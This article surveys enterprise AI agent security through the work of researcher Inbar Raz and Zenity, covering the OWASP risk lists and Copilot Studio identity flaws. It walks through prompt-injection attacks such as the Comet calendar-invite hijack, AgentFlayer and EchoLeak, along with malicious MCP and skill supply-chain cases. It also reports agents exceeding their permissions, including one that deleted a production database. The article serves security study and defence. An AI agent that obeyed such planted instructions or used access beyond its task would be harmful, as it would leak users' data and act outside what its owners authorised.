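# Inbar Raz on securing autonomous AI agents in the enterprise

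## Inbar Raz, Zenity and the OWASP risk lists

Inbar Raz is a security researcher and, since July 2023, vice president of research at Zenity, a company that sells software for securing AI agents. An AI agent uses a language model to choose actions and carry them out through other software, whereas a chatbot only answers. Raz speaks about what happens when businesses connect agents to their own data. The agents tend to get more access than they need, their actions are hard to tell from an employee's, and strangers can steer them by planting instructions in content they will read.

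Raz came to AI late in a long career. According to Zenity Labs' *Inbar Raz*, a biography on the site of the company's research arm, he started programming at nine and reverse engineering (taking finished software or hardware apart to work out how it functions) at fourteen. That page gives his experience as close to 30 years, while the speaker note in KuppingerCole's *AI Agents, Synthetic Identity & Agent Identification* (2026), the programme of a conference session in May 2026, gives it as more than 30. The Org, a directory of company staff, lists his career from 2006, starting with a section leader's post in Israeli military intelligence. He then built the malware and vulnerability research group at Check Point from 2011 and a research group at PerimeterX from 2015, worked on aviation and car security at Argus, and joined Hunters as head of research in 2021. Much of this work involved finding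 how a product fails when someone attacks it, and little of it involved language models.

### What makes an agent different

With a chatbot, a person types a question and a language model produces text. If the text is wrong or malicious, someone still has to read it and act on it before anything happens. A copilot is an AI assistant connected to a user's work software and data, so it can search that person's mail or draft a reply, but it acts when the user asks. An agent gets a goal, plans the steps, performs them, checks the results and continues. Otto (2026), in *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*, adds that agents often work with an employee's authority and do not behave the same way every time. The categories overlap in practice, since a copilot with enough functions switched on behaves much like an agent.

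An agent acts through tools, which are functions it can call, such as a database query, a payment form or a command that sends email. To use them, it needs credentials (passwords, keys or access tokens) that identify it to other systems. Many agents also have memory, meaning notes that carry over from one session to the next.

Suppose a company's invoice agent reads the accounts inbox, enters payments under an accountant's login and remembers each supplier's bank details. A forged invoice that fooled a chatbot would produce a false statement, but the same invoice could make this agent pay a thief. If the agent saved the forged bank details to its memory, it would pay the thief again next month. The damage could also spread to anything else the accountant's login gives the agent access to.

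Older security controls are poor at catching this because they mostly check whether an account has permission for what it is doing, and in the invoice case the account does. "A perfectly valid request can still be the wrong action," Kunal Anand, chief product officer of the security company F5, wrote in a post that Otto quotes.

### Zenity, from low-code apps to agents

Ben Kliger and Michael Bargury, both formerly of Microsoft, founded Zenity in 2021, before the generative AI boom, according to Globes' *F5 to acquire Israeli cybersecurity co Zenity for $900m* (2026). Its first market was low-code and no-code platforms, on which office workers with no programming training assemble apps from ready-made parts. An older biography of Raz, BSidesTLV's *Inbar Raz*, describes Zenity only as a platform for securing and monitoring that kind of development. The Zenity Labs version adds generative AI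 and AI agents to the description of the company but is otherwise almost word for word the same.

The move from low-code apps to AI agents was shorter than it looks, because the same login problem carries over. A low-code app often keeps the login of whoever built it, so everyone who opens the app acts with the builder's access. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, describes such a case in its list of risks from "citizen development", its term for software that ordinary staff make. A user of the app views, alters or deletes records that should be off limits, and the database log shows only the trusted builder. An agent put in place of the app still has the builder's login, but it also decides what to do with it.

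Zenity raised $125 million in August 2026, Gordon (2026) reported in *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity's $125 million Norwest-led round*. Norwest led the round, and SoftBank Vision Fund 2, Hitachi Ventures and LG Technology Ventures joined. Kliger told Gordon that the company focuses on regulated industries such as finance, health care and energy. He would not disclose the valuation, which Globes later put at $500 million.

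Four months later, on 3 December 2026, F5 agreed to buy Zenity. F5 sells network management and security software, including tools that inspect and block traffic on its way to applications and AI models. *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M* (Deutscher, 2026) and Otto both give the companies' own figure of about $700 million, while Globes reports $900 million, made up of $750 million in cash and $150 million in stock. Leaving out the stock does not explain the difference, since the cash alone exceeds $700 million. The lower figure may exclude cash that Zenity already held, as buyers' quoted prices sometimes do, and Zenity had just raised a good deal of it, but this is a guess. The companies' figure is safer to use because Globes does not give a source for its breakdown. F5 expects to complete the purchase by April 2027 if regulators approve. Raz gave his May 2026 talks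 before the deal, as an employee of an independent start-up.

### OWASP and its two lists

OWASP publishes free material on software security, most of it produced by volunteers. Its work is divided among separate projects, and OWASP's *Project Website Status* counted 244 of them in January 2025. Its best-known product is a list of the ten most critical risks in web applications, which many companies check first. One of its projects, the GenAI Security Project, now maintains two similar lists for AI.

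The newer list is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, or Agentic Top 10, which the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) released on 10 December 2025. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed over more than a year. A review board with members from the US standards agency NIST, the European Commission, the Alan Turing Institute and other organizations then evaluated the list. The entries below use the names from Zenity's *The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, with short explanations based on the same post.

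| Entry | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| 1. Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker changes what the agent is trying to do, typically through prompt injection (planted text that the model obeys) |
| 2. Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool to harmful effect |
| 3. Identity and Privilege Abuse | An attacker exploits access that the agent inherited or never needed |
| 4. Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A model, plug-in or other outside component turns out to be compromised |
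| 5. Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes and runs code that serves an attacker |
| 6. Memory and Context Poisoning | False material in the agent's memory keeps distorting later work |
| 7. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept forged or altered messages from one another |
| 8. Cascading Failures | A small error spreads through later steps before anyone notices |
| 9. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People believe an agent that an attacker has manipulated |
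| 10. Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its authorised goals while appearing to comply |

One incident can involve several of the ten risks. In the invoice example, a single forged email would hijack the agent's goal, make it misuse its payment tool and exploit the accountant's login, and poison its memory.

The older list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications (LLM Top 10), covers anything built on a large language model, whether or not it acts by itself. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced a new edition on 2 September 2026. Hundreds of experts contributed, and the project added a check on their judgement. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said that the project had tested that judgement against thousands of real incidents and used the evidence to sharpen the priorities. Excessive agency, OWASP's name for giving an AI system more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task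 needs, ranked third. In the same announcement, Bargury called it the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly.

### Who did what

Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, reviewed the Agentic Top 10. In the slides *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the list's two leaders, names him alongside reviewers from NIST, the Turing Institute, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Bargury also co-leads an OWASP project for scoring the severity of AI vulnerabilities. Kayla Underkoffler, Zenity's director of AI security and policy advocacy, led the writing of the first entry, Agent Goal Hijack. Rock Lambros is on the core team of the Agentic Security Initiative, the OWASP group behind the list. His speaker biography, *Kyriakos Lambros*, lists him as Zenity's director of AI standards and governance, but the December 2025 release quoted him only as head of his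 own firm, RockCyber.

Something similar happened with Keren Katz, who led the list with John Sotiropoulos. OWASP's release gave Katz's employer as Tenable, another security company. A later Zenity post referred to "Zenity's own Keren Katz", and by December 2026 Otto was reporting that Zenity Labs co-leads the Agentic Top 10. That is fair given where Katz works now, but it overstates what Zenity contributed while the list was being made.

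Raz's own role at OWASP is less clear. The conference programme of May 2026 lists him as "Project Lead, OWASP Foundation" without naming a project, and his Zenity Labs biography mentions no OWASP role. OWASP's *Project Leaders*, an index of projects, names very few leaders and does not settle the question. Raz is also missing from the acknowledgements of the citizen development list, which include both Underkoffler and Bargury. At the conference he took part in a session billed as an update on OWASP's agentic AI work, so his project is probably about agents, but it is not known which one it is. There is no good basis for crediting him with either Top 10.

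### A vendor among the authors

Zenity sells protection against risks that its staff help OWASP define, and it is open about the connection. In its post on the Agentic Top 10, the company pairs every entry with a remedy, names its own technology in four of the remedies, and describes what security teams now need as "exactly the architecture Zenity built from day one". Lambros's employer is just as open about the commercial side of standards work. In its post about Katz, it tells security chiefs that companies will increasingly include such specifications in their purchasing requirements, and that a vendor's advice carries more weight if the vendor has contributed to them.

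Earlier, when Zenity's business was low-code security, Bargury led OWASP's low-code security project, according to SANS's *Michael Bargury*, and OWASP acknowledged Zenity's support on the project's page. The citizen development list that grew out of the project cites articles by Bargury and by Zenity. F5 also became a sponsor of the GenAI Security Project three months before it agreed to buy Zenity.

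The usual defence of the lists is that they have many authors, which is partly convincing. The Agentic Top 10 had more than 100 contributors and a board of outside reviewers, so no single company could have dictated its contents. But many of the firms praising it in OWASP's release, including Lasso, Straiker and Palo Alto Networks, also sell AI security. They compete with Zenity for customers and, like Zenity, benefit if buyers treat agent security as a separate category with its own budget. Reviewers from NIST or the Turing Institute, who have nothing to sell, are better evidence of the list's independence than another fifty vendors would be.

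The incident data are a better defence because they can contradict the experts. However, OWASP describes checking against incident data only for the LLM Top 10, and Zenity was most directly involved in writing the other list. A high rank also shows only that a risk matters, not that a particular product reduces it. Still, excessive agency doesn't fit the cynical reading well, because the most obvious remedy is to give the agent less access, and a company can start doing that without buying anything.

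### The record of Raz's views

Most of Raz's public arguments about agents come from talks. The fullest record is a pair of twenty-minute sessions on 21 May 2026. One was a talk titled "Artificial Counter Intelligence", and the other was a conversation with Jonathan Care, an analyst at the conference's organiser, KuppingerCole, about OWASP's work. The machine-made transcripts of both garble technical terms, so their exact wording may be wrong. According to the talk's abstract, companies have rushed AI into products before it matured, and attackers with strong models can now leave an agent to work overnight and have a usable exploit by morning. Raz wants principles and guardrails that would let people trust AI, which the abstract qualifies with "(sort of)".

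In his talks, Raz often describes attacks that other people discovered. Otto says Zenity Labs has more than 30 threat researchers. They also present their own work. Zenity advertised a talk by its researcher Tamir Sharbat at OWASP's November 2025 conference in Washington, on compromising a company without the victim clicking anything. Several of Raz's talks draw on this shared research, and in those he is speaking for a team.

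## Excessive permissions and borrowed identity

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the weakness that lets a system take damaging actions "in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs" from a language model. The definition applies whether the cause is an attacker's planted instructions, a badly worded request or a model error.

OWASP names three root causes, and all three appear in its example of an assistant meant to summarise a person's incoming email. The plug-in the developer picks can also send messages (excessive functionality), its login permits more than reading (excessive permissions), and it sends without asking anyone (excessive autonomy). An email with hidden instructions can then make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive material and forward it to a stranger. A read-only plug-in or a read-only login would prevent this. So would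 requiring the person to press "send", provided they check the message first.

Excessive agency differs from an access-control error, in which a system lets an account do something that company policy forbids, perhaps because a check is missing, and an engineer can fix the fault. With excessive agency, every check may work properly, because someone deliberately granted the agent access that its task never needed. In a failure of agent identity, the agent borrows somebody else's account, so nobody can tell afterwards whether the person or the agent did something, or restrict one without restricting the other. Excessive agency and borrowed identity tend to occur together, because an employee's login is the quickest way to get an agent working and it comes with all of the employee's access.

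### The 2024 case against Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's platform for building custom assistants on company data, largely without programming. Microsoft used to call these assistants bots or copilots and now calls them agents. Raz called Microsoft Copilot "rogue by design" in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, a thirty-minute talk at the hack.lu security conference on 24 October 2024. An earlier programme listed Bargury and Raz as joint speakers, so the argument was probably Zenity's as much as Raz's.

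According to the outline of *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, a new bot was by default exposed to the internet, required no login, and was open to the whole company. Even if the maker, Microsoft's word for the employee who builds the bot, asked for a login, the platform might not enforce it. Everyone who used the bot also acted under its maker's identity. The bot could reach company data through more than 1,500 connectors, using stored credentials that the user did not know about, including tokens that renew access without a new login.

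Raz also objected that logs did not separate the assistant's activity from the person's, and that a bot could read a document labelled sensitive and repeat its contents without the label. Companies' data loss prevention software relies on such labels to stop confidential material from leaving, so it may let the unlabelled text through.

Zenity planned to release a tool called CopilotHunter with the talk. It searched for publicly reachable bots and used AI-generated questions to extract company data from them. Raz promised findings from thousands of accessible bots, including company credentials. The outline does not break down these bots, and "accessible" could describe anything from a harmless customer-help bot to one that exposes payroll data.

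### One shared bot, step by step

A bot that borrows its maker's identity has the same login problem as low-code apps. In a hypothetical case, an HR manager builds a bot to answer questions about holiday allowance. She connects it to the personnel database by signing in with her own account, and the platform stores the connection. The bot works, so she shares it with the whole company.

A salesman asks how many days off he has left. The bot queries the database through the HR manager's account and gives the right answer. Then he asks what his team leader earns. The database returns the figure because the HR manager is allowed to read salaries. Only the manager's instructions to the bot now protect the payroll, and people can often persuade a language model to ignore its instructions.

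The salesman can use the manager's account only in the ways the bot's tools allow, so a tool that ran one fixed query about leave would have kept the damage small. A general database tool with write access might let him raise his own salary.

The database log shows the HR manager looking up a salary at 14:05. A chat transcript might show the salesman's question, but an investigator would have to think to match it to the log entry by time. There may also be no transcript, because Microsoft (2025) gave administrators an option to stop recording them to protect users' confidentiality. Security engineers call this kind of fault a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its legitimate power for someone who lacks that power. Alex Olivier, writing for the OpenID Foundation, says that giving an unpredictable system delegated access creates exactly the conditions for this fault.

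One fix is to make the bot use each person's own login, which Microsoft now supports. The bot asks the salesman to sign in and queries the database as him, so the salary question fails because he doesn't have access to that record. But someone has to be there to sign in, and Microsoft warns that agents that run overnight or on a schedule will stop working.

The other fix is to give the bot its own identity, with an account that can read holiday balances and nothing else. The salary question fails again, the log records the request under the bot's name, and the security team can shut the bot off without locking the HR manager out. But the salesman can still get his team leader's holiday balance, since the bot's account can read everyone's. To stop that, the bot has to pass along the user's identity, and the database has to check that person's rights as well.

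### What Microsoft has changed

Microsoft has responded to most of the 2024 complaints, though usually by giving administrators a switch and leaving the default where it was.

The exception is Raz's complaint about anonymous access, which was already becoming outdated when he made it. Documentation Microsoft published before the talk describes sign-in as the default for new copilots. Microsoft set up the older "classic" agents to require no login. Microsoft's *Data policy example* confirms that new agents require a Microsoft login by default, but makers can still turn it off, and then anyone with the link can chat with the agent. Administrators can forbid this with a control that Microsoft offers in preview.

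*Org-Wide Sharing Control for Agents Built in Copilot Studio lite*, a Microsoft notice republished by itelio, describes a control introduced in October 2025. It lets administrators decide who can share agents built in the simpler "lite" version of Copilot Studio with the entire organization. By default, everyone can share them this way.

Makers can also still lend their credentials by default, because the administrator block that Microsoft scheduled for 25 August 2026 starts switched off, according to another notice that itelio copied. Microsoft's *Enforce safe sharing by detecting credential oversharing* (2026) describes a check that would apply more directly to the HR bot. It stops people from sharing agents that depend on the maker's login, so the manager would have run into it when she tried to share the bot. Microsoft's release plan put the preview in July 2026 and general release in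 September.

Attribution has improved most. Since 18 March 2026, Copilot Studio has automatically created a separate identity for each new agent unless the company opts out, and Microsoft says its logs attribute the agent's actions to that identity. Owners of older agents must rebuild them by hand to get separate identities. Microsoft advises against doing this with heavily used agents until it has a migration tool, so the agents a company depends on most may go longest without their own identities. Even a new agent's identity presumably helps less when one of its tools logs in as the maker, because the request still reaches the database under the maker's account.

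The remaining fixes are partial. In May 2025 Microsoft began previewing a feature that applies sensitivity labels from some data sources to an agent's output. Microsoft also removed the need to store secrets when registering a bot in its account directory, but this is narrower than Raz's complaint, which was about stored logins to company data.

### The inheritance argument

In 2024, Raz reported Microsoft's general defence that copilots are secure because they inherit the user's permissions and controls. He replied that this amounts to impersonation by design. His criticism is fair with regard to the logs, but he overlooks the merits of Microsoft's argument. An assistant that can open only what its user can open gives that user no new access, so the salary question fails once the HR bot uses each person's own login. The company can also rely on permissions it already maintains.

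The argument fails when the instructions come from someone other than the user. The standard example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Okta, a company that sells login and access management, says the attacker sends an email with hidden instructions. Copilot reads it, collects data from the OneDrive and SharePoint files it can reach, and sends the data out through trusted Microsoft domains, without a click from the victim. Copilot had permission for every step. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and Microsoft patched it in June 2025, before any mass exploitation.

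Having an assistant inherit a user's permissions keeps the user from seeing files they aren't allowed to open, but it doesn't stop an outsider from using that user's access. That access is often broad. Employees can open many files they would never think to look for, and an assistant can search them all.

Microsoft's advice has since moved considerably closer to Raz's position. In July 2026 it told companies to treat every agent as a "first-class principal", an account holder in its own right, with a dedicated identity, a named owner and a written purpose. The agent's roles should cover small tasks, such as creating a draft ticket, and any extra rights should expire when the job ends. Logs should record the agent's identity, the role it used, what it accessed and which user it was acting for. Microsoft also warns against relying on prompts where a hard limit on access is possible.

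The guidance explains well how permissions grow. A team gives an agent broad read access to find problems, then later wants it to fix them and adds broad write access instead of redesigning the role. An agent's access to email, files, tickets and code may also look harmless in each system, but combined it can allow actions that nobody approved. Microsoft still allows agents to act with a user's delegated rights, but it wants companies to decide and document whose authority applies before an incident occurs.

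### How common the problem is

Raz returned to these faults in the May 2026 talk that KuppingerCole recorded. He said Zenity still sees hard-coded secrets "all the time". These are passwords or keys written directly into an app or agent. They defeat least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires, because anyone who can open the resource has the credential. Raz attributed excessive agency mostly to sharing and was forgiving about it. He said Microsoft in particular built its copilot products around collaboration, so an employee's new automation is open to the whole organization until someone objects.

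This use of the term is looser than OWASP's. Sharing an agent lets more people direct it but doesn't change its functions, permissions or autonomy. When the agent runs on its maker's login, though, the effect is much the same.

Token Security, which sells identity controls for AI agents, reports similar habits. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, an interview with its chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, the company's research found that 51% of agentic chatbots' external actions use hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth, a standard way of granting limited access that the owner can revoke. It also found that 65% of the chatbots had never been used but still had working credentials. Apelblat blames convenience and the fact that many of the people building agents are office staff who know about passwords and keys but not OAuth. Token Security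 has its own reasons to alarm buyers, but its figures come from outside Zenity.

Zenity also paid for a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, ran online in September and November 2025. It received 445 responses from IT and security professionals. Zenity helped write the questionnaire, and the Alliance's analysts handled the data. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 53% of organizations have had agents exceed their intended permissions. The report's summary, Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), says more mildly that agents do so "occasionally or sometimes". Only 8% of respondents said it never happens. Kliger, Zenity's chief executive, called violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", which seems to count everyone who did not answer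 "never".

The phrase "intended permissions" is also ambiguous. It could refer to an agent that got past an access check, or to one that used access it had been given in an unexpected way. Only 16% of respondents were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents, so many of the answers must be rough impressions. The survey is reasonable evidence that security staff regard overreach as ordinary, but the 53% is not a measured rate of overreach.

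### Access or behaviour

Companies that sell identity software conclude that access comes first. Okta even calls every agent security problem "an identity and authorization problem wearing a different mask". The best argument for this view is that a limit on access holds even after an attacker has fooled the model, since a database will still reject an expired key. Okta cites the Salesloft Drift breach, which affected more than 700 organizations through access tokens that had stayed live for months after the work they served had ended. If the tokens had expired on time, nobody would have needed to judge anyone's behaviour to prevent the breach.

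Apelblat describes a subtler case, in which a support ticket asks for a password reset on an administrator's account. One agent reads the ticket and passes the account number to another. The second agent can reset any customer's password, and it resets this one because the request came from a trusted agent. Both agents work as designed, but neither checks whether the sender has any right to the account.

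Zenity responds by comparing two sessions of the same customer service agent. In the first, a customer asks for an account balance and gets it. In the second, the customer uploads a document in which an attacker has hidden instructions, and the agent starts collecting other customers' records to send elsewhere. The agent uses the same account and permissions both times, so nothing looks unusual in the access log. Zenity calls identity controls foundational but incomplete, and wants software to check whether each action fits the agent's purpose.

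The example is weaker than it looks because the agent's account, which Zenity says follows least privilege, can open any customer's record while serving one of them. OWASP recommends carrying out each request with the rights of the user it serves. Under that rule, the second session would fail at the first record belonging to another customer. A similar objection applies to an incident that Wise recounts for Zenity in *What Least Privilege Really Means for AI Agents*, in which an agent at a company called PocketOS used valid credentials to destroy a production database in nine seconds. The obvious lesson is to remove the agent's right to delete production databases.

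Zenity's point is stronger when the harmful act is something the agent is meant to do. An invoice agent, for example, must be able to pay suppliers. Limits on amounts and payees would help, but permissions can't block an inflated invoice while allowing an honest one from the same supplier, so a person or another system still has to judge the payment.

The companies disagree less on the details than their marketing suggests. Wise wants permissions to expire after a single step. Okta wants access to depend on the task, and says an agent should not export customer data to an outside address on instructions in an email attachment. Okta calls this authorisation, but it is a judgement about behaviour. Token Security, according to SecurityBrief UK, accepts that agents with identical authorisations can behave differently. Zenity's *The Right Identity and Privileges Don’t Guarantee the Right Behavior*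 advertises a product that takes its identity data from Okta and Microsoft.

They still differ over what to rely on, and the case for starting with narrow access is stronger. It is predictable, and a company can begin with the accounts it already has, whereas software that infers an agent's purpose from its activity will sometimes be wrong. But the more refined kind of access control is not quite ready. Okta writes that the technology exists today, but that it is still building its own version with selected customers. Forrester's *Identiverse 2026 Recap* (2026) describes the relevant standards as unfinished or less than a year old and product support as scarce, with organizations waiting for both to mature. For now, some agents will keep broader access than any one task needs, and companies most need to monitor the behaviour of those agents.

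## Manipulation through untrusted content and third-party code

Broad access does the most damage when a stranger can tell the agent what to do. This is often possible because a language model reads the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email the agent has just opened as one run of text, and works out what to do from the whole. Developers label the parts and train the model to put the user's wishes first. The model usually does, but nothing in the software guarantees that it won't treat a sentence in an email as a command.

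SQL injection was a similar problem, in which a visitor typed database commands into a web form and the site ran them. In mbgsec's *Pwn the Enterprise* (2025), a page of posts from his blog, Bargury considers it technically solved because software can now keep what visitors type separate from the commands. The strict grammar of database languages makes this possible, but ordinary language has no such line between content and instructions. A colleague's email asking for the contract to go to Anna may be exactly what the user wants the agent to act on, so a filter that removed every instruction would also make the agent much less useful. Max Corbridge, an ethical hacker who founded an agent security company, told SE Radio that blocking particular requests doesn't work well either, because an attacker can reword them almost endlessly.

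In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the manipulative text to the model, as the salesman might with the HR bot. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text in something the agent will read, such as an invoice or a web page. Indirect injection is usually worse for a company because the attacker needs no account there and uses the victim's access.

A zero-click attack succeeds without any action by the victim. Zenity uses the term a little loosely, since in many of its examples the victim asks the agent for something ordinary, such as a summary of new email. Bargury calls an attack zero-click if the victim doesn't have to do anything ill-advised, like clicking a strange link. That is a sensible definition, because staff training would not help against such attacks.

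### The meeting invitation

Raz's main example in May 2026 was Comet, a browser with a built-in agent that can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms. Perplexity makes Comet, although it is attributed to Anthropic in the transcript of the talk.

The attacker sends the victim a meeting invitation containing a link. When the victim asks Comet to help them prepare for the meeting, a request people really make, the browser reads the invitation, follows the link and obeys instructions hidden on the page. The attacker can then use whatever the browser can reach. Raz said his colleagues planted instructions in the agent's memory, extracted information and changed credentials.

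Zenity disclosed the research on 3 March 2026. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes a version in which the user asks Comet to accept the invitation. Comet then searches the folders on the user's computer, opens a file of passwords (dummy ones in the demonstration) and sends the contents to a site the researchers control. Comet warned the user after sending the data in one run and gave no warning in another, which ran in the background. A companion post from Zenity, also titled *PerplexedBrowser*, reports that the whole attack takes under a minute and that such files on a work computer may hold keys to cloud accounts and source code.

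The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* describes a second attack, which targeted the password manager 1Password. Its browser extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default, so Comet could open the user's vault and read the entries. In the worst version, Comet changed the account password and gave the attacker control of the whole account.

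Raz said the attack involved a chain of OWASP techniques but did not list them. Several entries in the Agentic Top 10 plausibly apply. Comet first takes on the attacker's task, which is Agent Goal Hijack. It carries out the task with ordinary browsing functions (Tool Misuse and Exploitation) in sessions where the user has already signed in (Identity and Privilege Abuse). The planted memory, which Zenity's write-up of the file theft does not describe, would be Memory and Context Poisoning. Comet also gives the user the expected answer at the end, according to Zenity (2026), so Human-Agent Trust Exploitation probably applies too. Excessive agency made the hijack damaging, since Comet could open local files and a password vault.

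Perplexity took the report seriously but was slow to fix the flaw. Zenity reported the file theft on 22 October 2025, and Perplexity acknowledged it on 4 December and delivered a fix on 23 January 2026. Four days later, Zenity found another way to reach the same files. Perplexity issued a second patch, and Zenity confirmed on 13 February that the attack no longer worked. Perplexity's code now blocks the agent from opening local files regardless of the model's output, but users can still open them.

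That fix blocks one thing an attacker could do with a hijacked agent, but attackers can still hijack the agent. To protect the password vault, 1Password, which traced the cause to Perplexity's Comet browser, added options to turn off automatic sign-in and to ask before filling in passwords. Comet also lets users block sensitive sites. The Decoder reports that users have to turn on all of these protections themselves. Multi-factor authentication would have prevented the account takeover but not the theft of individual passwords.

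### AgentFlayer and the WHY2025 talk

Raz had made the broader case nine months earlier at WHY2025, a hacker camp in the Netherlands. The abstract for the talk, *0click Enterprise compromise* (2025), promised attack chains against ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Einstein (Salesforce's assistant) and custom agents, some needing one bad click and others none. It also acknowledged that the industry has no real fix for prompt injection and called it "a security problem we can manage".

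Raz's talk drew on research that Zenity named AgentFlayer. According to Zenity (2025), Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat first presented it at the Black Hat conference three days before Raz's talk. Zenity Labs lists Raz as the author on the Spanish version of the write-up, but there is no record of whether he took part in the research itself.

Bargury's blog gives the results for each product as they stood in August 2025.

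| Product | What the attacker could do | Victim's part | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with Google Drive connected | Search the victim's Drive for keys, and plant memories that skew later advice | None (zero-click) | OpenAI fixed it and paid $1,111 |
| Copilot Studio agents open to the internet | Extract a demonstration company's entire customer database | None | Microsoft fixed it and paid $8,000 |
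| Cursor, a coding tool, connected to the ticket system Jira | Take secret keys from a developer's computer | None beyond asking about tickets | Cursor called it a known issue and closed the ticket |
| Salesforce Einstein | Redirect customers' email through the attacker's server | None beyond asking about cases | Salesforce said a fix was under way, gave no date and closed the ticket |
| Google Gemini | Give the victim false bank details or a phishing link | Acts on the bad answer (one-click) | Google closed the ticket |
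| Microsoft Copilot | Much the same as with Gemini | Acts on the bad answer | Microsoft closed the ticket |

"Fixed" here means only that the particular injection Bargury's team used had stopped working, as he explains, so another might still work. Salesforce accepted that there was something to repair, whereas Cursor left the problem to its customers, advising them to review each connection and use only trusted content. That advice is hard to follow with Jira, because some companies automatically turn incoming email into tickets, which lets anyone create one.

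The attacks in the last two rows are weaker than the compromise of a whole enterprise that the abstract describes, because a person still has to believe the assistant and make the payment or click the link. People may well do so, but that is closer to ordinary fraud, made more convincing because the message comes from the assistant.

### Other people's code

Instead of persuading an agent, an attacker can supply the code it runs. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data through small server programs. Others download skills, which are packages of instructions and code for a particular job. Raz treats the two as the same risk. In the talk KuppingerCole recorded, he said people forget that MCP involves code they didn't write.

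He also pointed out that operating systems can check a program's digital signature, while MCP servers have much less of that kind of infrastructure. Anyone can publish a server, and it may work perfectly for a month until its author uploads a malicious change and everyone who uses it pulls in the update. Security people call this a rug pull. Checking the package before installing it doesn't prevent this attack, because the malicious code hasn't been added yet.

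Raz's example was OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers as a personal assistant. A public repository of skills for it appeared around the time of its release. Some of the skills did what they advertised but also installed malware. Raz dated this to February 2026, from memory, and gave no figures. The case supports his point about running strangers' code, but he did not say that the skills became malicious through a later update.

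A better example of the bad update comes from Amazon. Bargury's blog reconstructs how, in July 2025, an attacker got permission to change the code of Amazon Q, a coding assistant, and inserted malicious instructions for it to follow. Amazon delivered this prompt injection through the software supply chain, in an official release on 17 July, and removed it in the next release less than two days later.

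Signing would have done little to stop the tainted release, since Amazon itself published it. A signature shows who issued a package and that nobody has altered it since. It helps against impostors such as postmark-mcp, a package that pretended to come from the email service Postmark and stole users' emails. SE Radio's notes list it as the first publicly documented malicious MCP server. But in a rug pull, the package's own author can sign the malicious update. A company can stay on a version it has already inspected, but it will then miss security fixes.

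### Are the attacks still easy?

According to Zenity's own account of the Comet attack, the researchers studied how the browser worked internally, set up test accounts and repeatedly revised their invitation. After that, the attack needed only one action from the victim. This account doesn't quite support the claim in the WHY2025 abstract that breaking into a well-protected company no longer takes careful planning.

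Zenity has since shown that the same class of attack works on AI browsers other than Comet. In August 2026, CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reported attacks on Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, ChatGPT Atlas and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge. In one demonstration, a single comment on X led Atlas to send phishing messages to all of a user's WhatsApp contacts. In another, a request to summarise email led Claude to expose the user's inbox and share their Google Drive.

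Some vendors issued fixes and others called the behaviour intended. Zenity reported the Claude and Atlas findings between December 2025 and January 2026, and SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* described both as still unpatched in August. Anthropic classed its reports as "informative", which in bug-reporting programmes means that a finding needs no immediate repair. OpenAI acknowledged the problem, which is hard to patch because Atlas is designed to read pages and act across a user's accounts. According to CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities*, OpenAI had said in December that such flaws were "unlikely to ever" be fully solved, though it expected to reduce the danger.

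There is less evidence of criminals doing this. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* notes that the browser research did not confirm widespread exploitation. Raz showed data from about 16 Zenity customers over roughly six months, in which prompt injection was among the three leading risks in people's interactions with language models. He had picked the customers himself and warned that they might not be typical. He gave no counts, and he spoke of people "trying stuff", so the data probably include many failed attempts. He also showed a post on X that invited AI agents to publish their stored passwords. Several accounts did, but he admitted that at least some of the replies were jokes. The malicious OpenClaw skills and the Amazon Q release are stronger evidence of real attackers, and both came through the supply chain.

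Models have become much harder to manipulate, at least in some settings. In Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, all 200 injection attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

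Newer models resist injection better. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's June system card, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. In adaptive attacks, the attacker adjusts to the model's responses. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI put the model's resistance at 99.99% for direct injection and 97.13% for indirect. The two companies used different tests, so these figures don't show whose models are more resistant. OpenAI's results do show that its model is weaker against indirect injection, which matters most for agents, than against direct injection.

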